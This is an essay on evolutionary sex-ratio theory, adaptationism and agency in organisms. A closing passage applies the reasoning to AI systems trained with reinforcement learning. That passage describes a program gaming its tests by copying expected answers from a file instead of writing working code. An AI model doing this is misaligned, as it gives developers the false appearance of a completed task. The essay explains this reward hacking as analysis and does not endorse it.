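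*Fetal inflammatory signals regulate maternal investment during marsupial pregnancy* (Stadtmauer, Maziarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking either of two inflammatory signals in pregnant grey short-tailed opossums made the fetuses heavier. The researchers had expected inflammatory signals from the fetuses to draw more food from the mother, in which case blocking them should have made the fetuses smaller. Blocking interleukin-1 made fetuses 14% heavier and reduced the average litter from 12.0 to 8.3. Blocking interleukin-6 made them 12% heavier without significantly changing their number.

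The researchers now think that interleukin-1 keeps weak fetuses alive but somewhat reduces the growth of all of them. Mothers would have reason to resist this. An opossum gives her young about fifty times as much through milk as through the placenta, so an extra survivor takes far more from her than a slightly heavier fetus does. The mother's uterus does make large amounts of two substances that block interleukin-1. The uterus also makes them in females that are not pregnant but have responded to a male's scent, which suggests that the mother's own hormones control their production.

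This may be conflict over the number of young rather than their size, but that explanation came after the original prediction failed. Also, only seven females received the interleukin-1 blocker. The result differs from the standard picture of a fetus taking more for itself, since the signal seems to help littermates. To confirm the conflict, researchers would have to show that mothers with the smaller litters went on to raise more young in total.

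### How much is in dispute

A fetus usually dies if its mother does, and a mother gains nothing from starving a healthy fetus, so any conflict over how much the fetus takes from her must fall within a limited range. Birth weight gives a rough idea of how wide that range might be. Furness studied about 3.5 million single births in the United States in 2022. The average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but deaths in the first weeks were rarest among babies of 3,500 to 3,700 grams. They were also rarest among babies born at 39 to 40 weeks of pregnancy, slightly later than the average of 38.45 weeks.

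Conflict could explain the gap if having a somewhat smaller baby leaves the mother better able to have others. The fetus and the mother also both have some influence over when birth happens. A review that Furness cites attributes 11–35% of the variation in the length of pregnancy to the fetus's genes and 13–23% to the mother's. But illness can make a baby both small and likely to die, and babies born early pull down the average, so part of the gap would exist without any conflict. Even if conflict explained the whole gap, its effect would be about 230 to 430 grams. A much larger baby would itself be in danger, because it might not fit through its mother's pelvis.

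## Is the record of success selective?

Sex ratios are the showpiece of adaptationism, the view that natural selection has shaped most traits of organisms into good solutions to the problems organisms face. In *A Touchstone in the Study of Adaptation*, Frank (2002) recalls that Hamilton wrote in the margin of one of Frank's early manuscripts that the sex ratio had become a touchstone in the study of adaptation. West and Herre (2002), in *Using sex ratios*, report that many biologists see the field as "the jewel in the crown of evolutionary ecology". Critics suspect that the field owes some of this reputation to biologists who retell its successes and explain away its failures.

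The retelling of John Werren's experiment on second females in *Nasonia* gives some support to the view that the record is selective. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, collected three descriptions of the same data. A 1983 textbook said the data met the predictions "with incredible precision". In 1985 Trivers invited readers to notice the close fit, beside a graph that left out some of the more deviant points. In 1986 another biologist saw "a great deal of scatter". None of them had said beforehand how large a mismatch would count as a failure.

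In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known complaint about explaining failures away. When one adaptive explanation fails, they said, biologists try another, and if they can't find one, they assume that one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* reports that adaptationists justify this by arguing that our knowledge of nature is always imperfect, so a mismatch between a model and the evidence shows that the model was wrong and someone should build a better one. A pluralist, who thinks that chance, development and inheritance also matter a great deal, would consider that selection might not explain the trait.

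Sex ratio research has many such replacements. Biologists have proposed unequal broods as the explanation for Wylie's crowded wasps, dispersal for *Melittobia*, inherited rank for primates, and insurance against having no sons for the spider mites.

Replacing a failed model is reasonable if someone then tests the new assumption separately. The model of unequal broods passed such a test, because it predicted a whole curve and Werren's wasps followed it on average. However, the direction of the effect was already known. Greeff and Newman point out that biologists had reported smaller second broods with a higher proportion of males in 1966 and 1972, before the models appeared in 1980. Genetic tests of how many mothers had laid in each fig could have made the theory look worse, but they improved the fit. The explanations for the primates and the mites have not yet passed a comparable test. But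 non-adaptive explanations are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, as Orzack and Sober say, so the complaint can't by itself favour the pluralists.

### Averages and individuals

Steven Orzack, who had bred the *Nasonia* strains with different sex ratios, objected more specifically that most tests compare a prediction with an average, and an average can match the prediction even if no individual is doing the best thing.

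Suppose females always lay in pairs, and half of them always produce 10% sons and the other half 40%. The average is 25%, which is what Hamilton's formula gives for two foundresses. The table uses the payoff already worked out for *Nasonia*.

| Her proportion of sons | Payoff beside a 10% female | Payoff beside a 40% female | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.93 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
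| 40% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

A female whose eggs were one-quarter male would do nearly 7% better than any female in the population, so something must have kept such females from evolving or spreading. A biologist who looked only at the average sex ratio would miss this and report a perfect fit.

Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober therefore separated three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation. Under the third claim, the trait is "locally optimal", meaning better than any alternative that wouldn't require a different kind of organism. Only this claim is adaptationism about the trait. An excess of daughters in a species with local mate competition supports the second claim but does not settle the third.

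Orzack and Sober's test requires a model's predictions to fit measurements of individuals, or of strains each bred from a single female, by ordinary statistical standards. It also requires that the individuals not differ significantly in how well they fit the predictions. Orzack and Sober looked through hundreds of published tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies with the necessary data.

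One test concerned a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. A female makes this choice about a dozen times in her six-week life. The behaviour passed the test in New Hampshire, where the mix of digging and entering matched the prediction and didn't differ between individual females, but the same model failed in Michigan.

The other was Orzack's own work on 12 strains of *Nasonia*. He compared predicted and observed sex ratios across groups of different sizes, and no strain showed a correlation statistically compatible with 0.95, the standard he had set. Most strains did change their sex ratios in the predicted direction. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important but that the wasps were not optimal.

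They proposed that biologists collect 40 or 50 such studies, and said they would accept adaptationism if, say, 45 of 50 traits passed. Years later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported that there were still very few studies with the right design.

### Objections to the test

The 0.95 standard is hard to defend. Greeff and Newman object that natural variation around the best sex ratio and errors in measuring the conditions that determine it both lower the correlation. Hamilton's formula gives 44% sons for eight females and 47% for sixteen, so a little variation can put those two groups in the wrong order. The standard is also too lenient in one respect, because Orzack used a correlation between ranks. Wasps that always produced half the predicted proportion of sons would have a correlation of 1.

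Another method is to estimate how much fitness the animals lose by departing from the prediction. In Greeff and Newman's fig wasps, the typical loss was only about 1%. But biologists usually calculate the loss from the equation that produced the prediction, so if the equation is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Greeff and Newman prefer to ask which of several models makes the data most probable. They then don't have to declare any model true, but the best one may still be poor.

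Differences between individuals are also stronger evidence against some models than others. In a large population at Fisher's equilibrium, every family sex ratio does equally well. Orzack and Sober reply that in a finite population a mother gains by producing the best ratio herself. They are right, but the gain shrinks as the population grows. Under local mate competition the gain doesn't shrink, as the comparison of the 10% and 40% females shows, so the differences between *Nasonia* strains are a real problem for Hamilton's model.

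Uniformity can also be misleading evidence of selection. Orzack and Sober thought that the human sex ratio probably passed their test, because men and women are about equal in number when they begin to reproduce and comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in the ratio. But the ordinary inheritance of X and Y chromosomes would produce much the same uniformity without selection. Orzack and Sober answer that slightly more boys than girls are born, which equal inheritance of the two chromosomes would not explain. This answer is fairly weak, since more deaths among female embryos could also produce the excess.

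Philosophers and biologists have also questioned what the test measures. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher argued in 1996 that whether a trait is optimal is a separate question from how important selection was, so a test of selection's importance shouldn't use optimality models. The test compares a selection-only model with models that add other causes, and Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the more complicated models will usually fit better simply because they have more parts to adjust.

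Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom mean to claim that selection is the only important influence on a trait. They often mean only that the model represents the role of selection correctly. This is a fair defence of most researchers who study wasp sex ratios, and it fits the evidence from *Nasonia* well. But a biologist who adopts it can't cite a close match between the model and the average as proof that each wasp does the best thing possible.

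*Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that selection is powerful, that adaptation is biology's most important question, and that looking for adaptation is the best way to begin research. The record on sex ratios supports the claim about research better than the claim about selection's power. Hamilton's formula led biologists to discover hidden species of fig wasp and mothers that count eggs, even where the ratios it predicted were wrong.

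### Which results reach print

Selective publication would make the theory look more successful than it is, even if every published study were sound. Suppose that sons and daughters are equally likely and that journals accept only statistically significant departures from equality. A study of 50 births would need at least 33 of one sex to be published, while a study of 1,000 would need about 53%, so every small published study would report a large bias. Researchers can also select which results to report within a study. Someone who tests five unrelated measures of a mother's condition has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result even if none of them affects the sex ratio.

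Marco Festa-Bianchet raised the problem for mammals in 1996, in a short paper whose title asked whether publication depended on the quality of the research or the direction of the results. In 2000 Richard Palmer looked for selective reporting by plotting the size of published effects against sample size, for bird sex ratios and two other subjects. If researchers report all their results, the plot looks like a funnel, with small studies scattered widely on both sides of the average and large ones close to it. Palmer's plots suggested that selective reporting was widespread, and he doubted that the effects were as large as they seemed.

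A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than selective reporting. For example, researchers may use small samples where they have good reason to expect a large effect. Palmer's other complaint, that biologists rarely repeat a study on the same species, is harder to answer. They usually test the idea on a new species instead, so they can mistake a failure to replicate for a difference between species.

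In the dispute over birds, the conclusion depends heavily on how studies are pooled. In 2004 John Ewen, Phillip Cassey and Anders Pape Møller combined studies of sex ratios in birds and concluded that control of offspring sex was not characteristic of breeding birds. Two years later they published a correction, and their revised analysis found evidence that birds do adjust the sex ratio of their offspring.

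Anyone who pools these studies has to decide which results count as positive, and the theory can often justify either direction. Ignoring direction is worse, because chance alone then produces an apparent effect. In studies of 50 births with no real effect, the average correlation is about 0.11 if one drops the minus signs.

That is larger than the effect Isobel Booksmythe and colleagues found in 2017, when they combined tests of whether females have more sons with attractive or high-quality mates. They counted effects in the opposite direction as negative. The average correlation was between 0.064 and 0.095, depending on the method, which means roughly 53–55% sons for the more attractive or higher-quality half of the males and 45–47% for the rest. It was statistically significant, but not after correction for an apparent excess of positive results. Effects were no clearer in experiments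 than in observational studies. Sampling error explained slightly less than half of the variation between results, so females may adjust sex ratios in some cases, but the researchers could not explain why results differed.

The evidence from wasps is much less vulnerable to this criticism. Only two of 33 fig wasp data sets went against the predicted direction when a second foundress was added. If both directions were equally likely, about 29 more data sets in the opposite direction would have to be unpublished. Journals have also published conspicuous failures of the theory, including the tests of *Nasonia* females that had mated with their brothers and the mites that produced more sons than predicted.

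### Predicting where adjustment should fail

Defenders of the theory reply that some apparent failures support it, because it also predicts where sex ratio adjustment should be weak or absent. This is a good reply only if they made the prediction before seeing the results, or based it on something they could measure without looking at the sex ratios.

Fig wasps provide one of the better examples. Allen Herre argued in 1987 that wasps should be most accurate in the situations they meet most often. He, Carlos Machado and Stuart West returned to the idea in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios* (2001), a study of 15 species. They asked whether a mismatch between the wasps' sex ratios and the model's predictions tests how well the wasps are adapted or how good the model is. Sex ratios alone can't answer that, but biologists can also count how often each number of foundresses occurs. Sex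 ratios were closest to the predictions in the most common situations, and individuals also varied least there. The idea predated this study, but Herre had proposed it after seeing similar data.

In 1973, Trivers and Willard published an argument implying that sex-ratio adjustment should be strongest where males compete most intensely. Three decades later, the pooled data on hoofed mammals showed a stronger effect in species whose males are much larger than females. West and Sheldon's argument about foresight also came long before the experiment on painted turtles, which found no adjustment but was too small to be a severe test.

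Biologists proposed other explanations only after the prediction failed. One is that male *Nasonia* might pass themselves off as their mates' brothers. That may be correct, but it can't yet count as a success for the theory.

The vertebrate theory would be easier to refute if biologists followed Wild and West and predicted how sex ratios should differ between populations, rather than the direction of bias in a single population. Biologists could state such a prediction before collecting any sex ratios.

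Sheldon, in *Recent studies of avian sex ratios*, gives two reasons for the theory's more modest success in birds. Researchers often could not identify the sex of chicks before many had died, and the theory and data needed for a prediction are complicated. DNA tests have largely solved the first problem and led to some striking results, including the one from the Seychelles warbler. But the effects in pooled data are still small, so the second reason now has to explain most of the difference.

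Reviews published since 2002 suggest that more than details remained to be worked out about sex ratios. That year, West and Herre wrote that one might argue that future work would mostly be "dotting i's and crossing t's". They raised this as a possible reason for losing interest, then argued that sex ratios were worth studying as a model for general questions. In 2007 Wild and West called the support from vertebrates equivocal. In 2022 Greeff and Kjellberg found no fig wasp that satisfied both the formula's predictions and its assumptions. Even for *Nasonia*, after more than thirty years of research on its sex ratios, Greeff and Newman could find only two studies of how wild populations are structured.

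The choice of trait is selective as well. West and Herre explain that sex allocation has a large, direct effect on fitness, that its trade-offs are easy to quantify, and that biologists can often measure it just by counting. Frank wrote that if the reasoning failed for sex ratios, its prospects for more complex traits would be poor. But success with this trait doesn't show that the reasoning will work for more complex ones.

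The table grades the main predictions. "Strong" means that the results matched the prediction and the best rival explanation fits them poorly. "Moderate" means that the results mostly matched, but a rival explanation or a lack of data leaves real doubt. "Weak" means that the effects were small, inconsistent or easy to explain in another way.

| Prediction and date | Already known | Direction or number | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
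|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal investment in sons and daughters (1884, 1930) | Most species have similar numbers of each sex | Number | Strong in skewed laboratory populations, weak as an account of ordinary 1:1 ratios | X and Y chromosomes give half sons anyway |
| More sons when more females share a patch (1967) | Wylie had reported it in *Nasonia* | Direction | Strong | Fig wasps lay sons first and run out of room |
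| The exact proportion for each number of females (1967, 1979) | The direction | Number | Moderate: fig wasps lay slightly too few sons, and *Nasonia* strains differ | Errors that cancel, such as miscounted mothers |
| Fewer sons in more inbred species, for the same number of females (1979–80) | Many inbred species have few sons | Number | Moderate: the expected differences are small | Shared ancestry |
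| A second female's sons depend on the relative size of her brood (1980) | Second broods are smaller and more male | Number | Strong on average, with wide scatter | Deaths among daughters |
| Mothers in good condition have more sons (1973) | Scattered records from mammals | Direction | Weak: small in hoofed mammals, inconsistent in primates | Deaths of male fetuses, selective publication |
| Whether a host gets a son depends on the other hosts (tested 1981) | Large hosts tend to produce daughters | Direction | Strong in *Lariophagus* | Deaths among female larvae in small hosts |
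| Fewer of the sex that competes at home, more of the sex that helps (1978 onwards) | Bushbabies have an excess of sons | Direction | Moderate: comparisons fit, but the warblers' pattern disappeared | Other differences between species |
| Ant workers obtain three times as much investment in females (1976) | Published counts and weights | Number | Weak: the corrected average is below 3:1 | Local mate competition |
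| Ant colonies specialise according to relatedness (1990–91) | Investment varies widely between colonies | Direction | Strong in wood ants, moderate across species | Control by the queen, as in fire ants |
| Young gain from more care than is best for the parent (1974) | Begging and weaning tantrums | Direction | Moderate: beetles and chimpanzees fit, but lifetime effects are unmeasured | Signals of need, quarrels over timing |
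| Chicks are greedier when their nestmates are half siblings (1974) | Chicks of many species beg noisily | Direction | Weak: one comparison fits, and a related one does not | Differences in food supply |
| A father's gene copies promote fetal growth and a mother's limit it (1989) | Mouse embryos with only paternal chromosomes had large placentas | Direction | Strong for *Igf2* and *Igf2r* in mice, mixed for other genes | Mothers silence growth genes to protect against unfertilised eggs |

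## Why the reasoning worked, and what it shows about goals

The clearest successes involve a few kinds of animal in a few kinds of situation, such as wasps sharing a host, wood ant workers, and fish populations with a skewed sex ratio. Six features help explain them. For each, the table gives a success that had it and a failure that seems to have lacked it.

| Feature | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
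| A payoff that biologists can count | *Nasonia* females laying second in a pupa: each daughter, and each mating by a son, leads to one brood | Seychelles warblers: a daughter who stays may help her mother or compete with her |
| Strong selection, repeated every generation | Lone foundresses: one who lays a tenth sons does 80% better than one who lays half | Spider mites: an extra percentage point of sons brought a gain of about 0.5%, and the ratio was still far from the prediction after 33 generations |
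| Heritable variation | Platyfish: families differ greatly in sex ratio, and skewed populations returned to equality | Spider mites under constant, intense competition: they lost the ability to adjust, perhaps because inbreeding had removed the genes for it |
| A mechanism that gives control | Wood ant workers, who can kill their brothers | Fire ant workers, who can't turn an unfertilised egg into a sister |
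| A reliable cue | *Nasonia* females that find a rival's eggs in a pupa | *Ceratosolen galili* females, which add sons even when the other foundress belongs to another species |
| Familiar circumstances | Fig wasps, which are most accurate with the numbers of foundresses they meet most often | Warblers moved to an empty island, which had almost nothing but daughters |

The first feature is more about what biologists could know than about the warblers. The birds might have been producing the better sex all along without anyone being able to tell.

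The average number of offspring is easy to calculate, but it can be the wrong quantity for predicting which type of animal will spread. *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, Birch's review of the 2018 book, discusses an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Animals of one type all have nine offspring in a year of good weather and one in a year of bad weather. Animals of the other type have either one or eight, but chance decides this separately for each animal, so the type averages 4.5 every year. The first type has the higher average, five. But over one good year and one bad year it multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, while the second multiplies by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. The second type therefore spreads, although an animal trying to have as many offspring as possible would choose the first gamble.

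*What Is Evolutionary Theory?* presents Fisher's result as an if–then statement. If parents mate at random and differ in their mix of sons and daughters, the sex ratio should evolve to 1:1. The model doesn't show how often populations meet those conditions. Heritable variation is easy to misjudge, because a trait that shows little today may have had plenty while it was evolving.

Comparing wasps with mammals can't show which features matter most, because wasps often have all six and mammals tend to lack several. West, Shuker and Sheldon had this problem in *Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact*, when they compared animals with different methods of sex determination. In their data, the vertebrates had sex chromosomes and mostly responded to the benefits of having helpers, while the invertebrates responded to competition between relatives. Weaker sex-ratio adjustment in vertebrates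 could therefore come from the chromosomes or from the kind of selection.

Comparisons within a species keep more of the features constant. *Nasonia* females control fertilisation in the same way whether they have found a rival's eggs or mated with a brother, and theory predicts a large effect in both cases. They change their sex ratio only in response to the eggs, which suggests that they can't reliably tell whether a mate is a brother. The warblers show that sex chromosomes don't always prevent control. In the late 1990s, *Sex allocation in relation to parental quality* noted that choosing the sex of an egg would save parents from investing in young they later sacrificed, but that nobody knew of a physiological mechanism that would allow it. It still treated the warblers as a spectacular exception to the generally poor evidence from birds.

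One species that fails to fit doesn't refute a model of this kind. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* compares the effect of mating patterns on sex ratios to the effect of smoking on cancer. Inbreeding makes an excess of daughters more likely, as smoking makes cancer more likely, and we should test either claim by comparing cases that are otherwise similar. The same applies to the six features. Since they come from known results, a fair test would score new species on them before anyone measured the sex ratios, and then check whether the high scorers fitted the theory better.

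### Explaining an equilibrium

A cup of coffee that has stood in an office for hours is at room temperature, however hot it started. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives this as an example of an equilibrium explanation, and puts many explanations from game theory and natural selection in the same category. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) argued that Fisher's account of the sex ratio is of this kind. It shows that a population would have reached equality from almost any starting point, without tracing the events that actually led it there.

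Suppose some parents have only sons and the rest have only daughters. By Shaw and Mohler's equation, if a fifth of the parents have sons, each of them scores 2.5 and each of the others scores 0.625. If four fifths have sons, the scores swap. If half have sons, every parent scores 1. A biologist who finds an even sex ratio can explain it without knowing whether males or females were once in excess.

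Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* sets out Sober's distinction between global and local equilibria. A population reaches a global equilibrium from any starting point except a few states that it can never leave. For example, a population in which every parent had only sons would die out. A population reaches a local equilibrium only from a limited range of starting points, so an explanation must also include the fact that the population began within that range.

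Strategic reasoning did better with sex ratios than with begging partly because Fisher's argument leads to one outcome from nearly any starting point, whereas the signalling models have many equilibria. Having a single equilibrium that populations can reach from most starting points is therefore a good candidate for a seventh feature.

Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Sober thought that a list of possible paths may not identify the cause of the outcome. Pendergraft replies that the explanation still gives causal information, because it describes the constraints that make all the paths lead to the same outcome. On either view, the explanation requires very little knowledge of what happens inside the organism, so biologists' success in predicting *Nasonia* sex ratios told them very little about the mechanism.

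### An equality that nobody aims at

People have long taken a steady sex ratio as a sign that someone intended it. John Arbuthnot cited 82 successive years of London christenings in which boys outnumbered girls as evidence of divine providence. In the debate that followed, which Sober describes, the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli replied that the records were what one would expect if each birth had an 18 in 35 chance of being a boy. Abraham de Moivre answered that a die with 18 white faces and 17 black ones must have had a maker who wanted those proportions.

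Bernoulli described the mechanism behind each birth, and de Moivre asked why it was set that way. Düsing and Fisher later answered de Moivre's question without invoking a maker, but readers can easily put the parents in the maker's place and say that they aim at equality.

In Fisher's argument, an equal sex ratio is a property of the population, not any parent's aim. When males and females are equally common, every mix of sons and daughters does equally well, so a parent that wanted grandchildren would have no reason to prefer one mix to another. When one sex is scarcer, such a parent would do best to have only that sex. Equal numbers of sons and daughters are therefore never its single best choice.

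Traffic can behave in a similar way. If drivers switch to whichever of two roads is faster, the journey times tend to become equal, though no driver cares about that. Drivers do want a short journey, but parents need no goal in Fisher's case, since the ratio would change in the same way if they inherited different tendencies to have sons.

At Hamilton's equilibrium, unlike Fisher's, a female who departs from the predicted sex ratio does worse, so the prediction applies to each female as well as to the population. But if patches always had two foundresses and all females inherited a fixed ratio of one quarter sons, they would match the prediction without responding to anything.

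### A rule or a goal?

Facultative adjustment looks more like pursuit of a goal, because the same female lays different broods in different circumstances. But she may be following a fixed rule, such as laying more sons when she finds eggs in the pupa. Or she may represent an outcome, such as having many grandchildren, and do whatever she expects to bring it about. The second interpretation attributes a goal to her, and it implies that she would pursue that outcome in new circumstances too.

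Successful predictions in ordinary circumstances can't decide between the two readings. In discussing Arbuthnot, Sober uses the principle that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Werren's second females laid broods close to the predicted curve on average, but this is about equally probable under either reading, so observing more broods of the same kind would not favour either one.

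To separate the two, an experimenter has to break the link between the cue and the payoff, for example by killing the first female's eggs before the second female arrives. Extra sons would then be useless, because they would have no other mother's daughters to mate with.

| What the second female finds | If she follows a fixed rule | If she pursues grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Live eggs | More sons | More sons |
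| Dead eggs that she can't tell from live ones | More sons | More sons |
| Dead eggs that she can recognise as dead | More sons | Few sons |
| No eggs, but a new signal that she has learned means rivals' young | Few sons | More sons |

The second row matters because an animal with a goal can also be deceived. Some of the fig wasps that added sons beside companions unable to lay eggs may have been deceived. The *Nasonia* females come closer to the third row. They distinguished between two species when choosing a host but not when choosing a sex ratio, as the fixed rule predicts. Even if they had distinguished between the species in both choices, a sceptic could still have proposed a more complicated rule, so the strongest evidence for a goal would come from responses to signals that no ancestor had met.

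Psychologists have better tests for animals that experience the results of what they do. Okasha describes two criteria that Anthony Dickinson proposed. The first is that a rat trained to press a lever for food should stop pressing after it has been conditioned to dislike the food. If it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The second is that if the food starts to depend on a different action, the rat should be able to learn this. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha considers the second too strict, because an animal might act on simple beliefs and desires without working out what causes what. Neither test transfers easily to *Nasonia*, since a wasp flies off long before her grandchildren exist and can't learn from how many she has.

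An animal may also have a goal that differs from the payoff that shaped its behaviour. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light, and they will also follow artificial light. Moving probably helps them because the light level usually goes with something else that matters, such as safety from predators. If the plankton have a goal at all, the experiments suggest it is a certain level of light, which they would pursue even where it didn't help them survive.

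Complicated behaviour isn't enough to show a goal either. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to study the route first. But Okasha cites experiments suggesting they steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. He thinks some other animals probably act on beliefs and desires, and scrub jays are one of the more persuasive examples. They delay hiding food while other birds are watching and choose places the others can't see. So the argument against goals in wasps depends on evidence about wasps and doesn't extend to animals in general.

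### When to treat an organism as an agent

Okasha treats talk of what an organism wants as a metaphor, but thinks it can still capture something real. An organism's traits often work together towards survival and reproduction, which he calls unity of purpose. This unity sometimes fails. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. Asking what would be best for the ant gives the wrong prediction, because the climb helps the parasite complete its life cycle.

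In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, another review of the 2018 book, Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no general theorem shows that selection maximises fitness. Okasha therefore wants observational evidence for each claim that an animal's traits are close to the best possible.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks that Okasha pays too much attention to whether organisms fit the description of an agent and too little to whether treating them as agents produces good predictions. Scientists routinely use false assumptions, as when ecologists allow fractions of a rabbit in their models of rabbit populations. Gardner adds that people often solve a logical problem more easily when it involves agents with goals, so thinking of organisms as agents helps biologists find effects they might otherwise miss. He also distinguishes saying that a trait has an optimum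 from saying that animals have reached it. A biologist can use the optimum to predict how species will differ while accepting that none of them has quite reached it.

This is a good defence of strategic reasoning, and the experiments on second females support it. But the reasoning has been much more useful for predicting a wasp's second brood than for predicting whether a well-fed deer will have a son, so Gardner's standard also has to be applied case by case. The standard leaves open whether organisms have goals, since reasoning as if they did could be useful even if they don't.

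In Gardner's approach, the biologist must specify who the agent is and what it is trying to maximise, which can be difficult even in Hamilton's model. Sober compares females that lay five sons and five daughters with females that lay one son and nine daughters. If each daughter has ten young, two females that each lay five sons produce 100 grandchildren, a mixed pair produces 140, and two that each lay one son produce 180. The pair does best when both lay mostly daughters. Within a mixed pair, however, the female with five sons does better, because her sons get five sixths of the matings. Sober describes the sex ratio that evolves as a compromise between selection among groups and selection within them. It is also the ratio each female would choose for herself, given what the others do. Both descriptions give the same number of sons, so we can't tell which is right by counting them.

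Birch thinks agent language fits organisms better than watches or genes. A watch has many parts that serve one purpose, but nobody explains it by what it wants. He suggests that organisms differ because they are well adapted and also behave flexibly, so they face something like a choice between options. Genes don't face such choices, so when biologists imagine a gene choosing which form to take, they are using a story to summarise how the forms change in frequency. Birch considers this story a much richer fiction than treating an organism as an agent.

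By Birch's standard, a *Nasonia* female at a used pupa can reasonably be treated as an agent, since she can lay many different broods. The case is much weaker for a mammal whose young inherit an X or a Y at random, at least regarding the sex of her offspring, even if the population's sex ratio is exactly what Fisher predicted. The fig wasp that lays sons first and then runs out of room is somewhere in between, because her brood changes with the circumstances but she does the same thing each time until she has to stop.

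### Two agents in one family

Parent–offspring conflict requires more of the idea of an agent, because the theory needs two agents with different optima. If the siblings are genetically identical, there is no battleground. Gardner makes a similar point about groups of identical individuals, where what is best for the individual is also best for the group, so a biologist can treat either as the agent and make the same prediction.

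The theory also makes less definite predictions when the offspring has no single goal. If the mother is likely to change mates, the gene copies a fetus got from her favour a different amount of food from the copies it got from its father. A biologist can still calculate the amount each copy would favour, but to predict how much the fetus will try to take, they must also know which copies are active and how strongly each affects growth.

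The agents in this case are physical copies of a gene. Gardner points out that the same version of a gene may come from the mother in one fetus and from the father in another, so it makes no sense to say the version itself has a mother's or a father's interests.

Parents can lack unity too. Okasha imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. The gene could spread even though it would leave her with fewer surviving young. A biologist who asked what she would choose would wrongly predict that she spares them, and would also misplace the parent's edge of the battleground. When two parents care for the young, "the parent" may be two agents with different optima, for example if the father is unlikely to sire the mother's next brood.

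Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree, and that people remain agents despite much inner conflict. He is probably right. In the earlier food example, the gene copy a fetus inherits from its mother does best when the fetus takes four units. The copy from its father also does best at four under strict lifelong monogamy, but at about seven if a quarter of the mother's later children have a different father, and at 16 if half do. Treating the fetus as one agent is therefore a good approximation in species that rarely change mates, but not in those that often do.

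## What a trained system would need to share

People who try to predict what AI systems will do often reason as biologists do about wasps. They ask what a system would do if it wanted a high score in training, and predict that. They usually have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict human text and then usually go through reinforcement learning too.

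Each of the six features behind the biological successes has a counterpart in such a system.

| Feature in organisms | Counterpart in a trained system | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A payoff that biologists can count | A scoring rule that people know and that training really applies | Only if the developer discloses the rule, and even then the scorer may not follow it |
| Strong selection, repeated every generation | Frequent scoring, with clear differences in reward between better and worse behaviour | Not without the training records |
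| Heritable variation | Enough variety in what the program tries for better behaviour to turn up | Partly: repeated runs show how much the finished program varies, but not what it tried earlier |
| A mechanism that gives control | The ability to carry out the better behaviour | Mostly, by testing each part of the task separately |
| A reliable cue | Information that tracks the score | Partly, by changing one input at a time |
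| Familiar circumstances | Use in circumstances like those of training | Only if the developer discloses what the training covered |

The first row causes more trouble with programs than with wasps. A biologist knows that selection depends on reproduction even in a species they have never seen, but a developer chooses a program's reward and may choose badly. Suppose a developer wants working software and rewards any code that passes a set of tests. A program that finds the expected answers in a file and copies them gets full marks. An observer who knows the scoring rule can predict the copying, but would expect honest work if they knew only what the developer wanted.

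The third row matters because reward can only strengthen behaviour that the program sometimes shows. If a better method turns up once in 10,000 attempts and training consists of 1,000 attempts, training has only about a one in ten chance of ever rewarding it.

### An illustration: a program that chooses sex ratios

In an invented example, software decides the sex of every offspring in a simulated version of the earlier population, in which 20 males and 80 females have 800 young. If one parent had a son instead of a daughter, there would be 21 males and 79 females. The son would father about 38 young, whereas the daughter would have borne ten, but the population would have 790 young instead of 800.

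| What training scores | Effect of one more son in place of a daughter | Where the sex ratio settles |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate programs, each by its own share of the grandchildren | About 38 grandchildren through that offspring instead of 10 | Half sons |
| One shared program, by the population's total | 790 young instead of 800 | As few sons as will suffice |
| One shared program, with each choice scored by the grandchildren it brings | About 38 grandchildren through that offspring instead of 10 | Half sons |

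The first row repeats Fisher's argument with programs in place of parents. In the second row, if a male can mate with at most 20 females, training should settle at five males and 95 females in every hundred, because with only four males, 16 of the 96 females would go unmated. A hundred animals in that ratio have 950 young, nearly twice the 500 that an equal sex ratio gives.

The third row shows that the number of programs doesn't decide the outcome. A single program can also settle at equality if training compares each choice with the others instead of rewarding them all for the total. Knowing only that the developer rewarded reproduction is therefore not enough to tell whether to predict a half or a twentieth.

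Suppose the sex ratio settles at half, as predicted. The program might toss a coin for each offspring, or work out which sex is scarcer and produce that one. Both methods do equally well while the population stays balanced, so the correct prediction gives no reason to prefer either explanation. But in a population of 20 males and 80 females, a parent using the coin toss would have about half sons, while a parent producing the scarcer sex would have only sons.

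### The same behaviour from different goals

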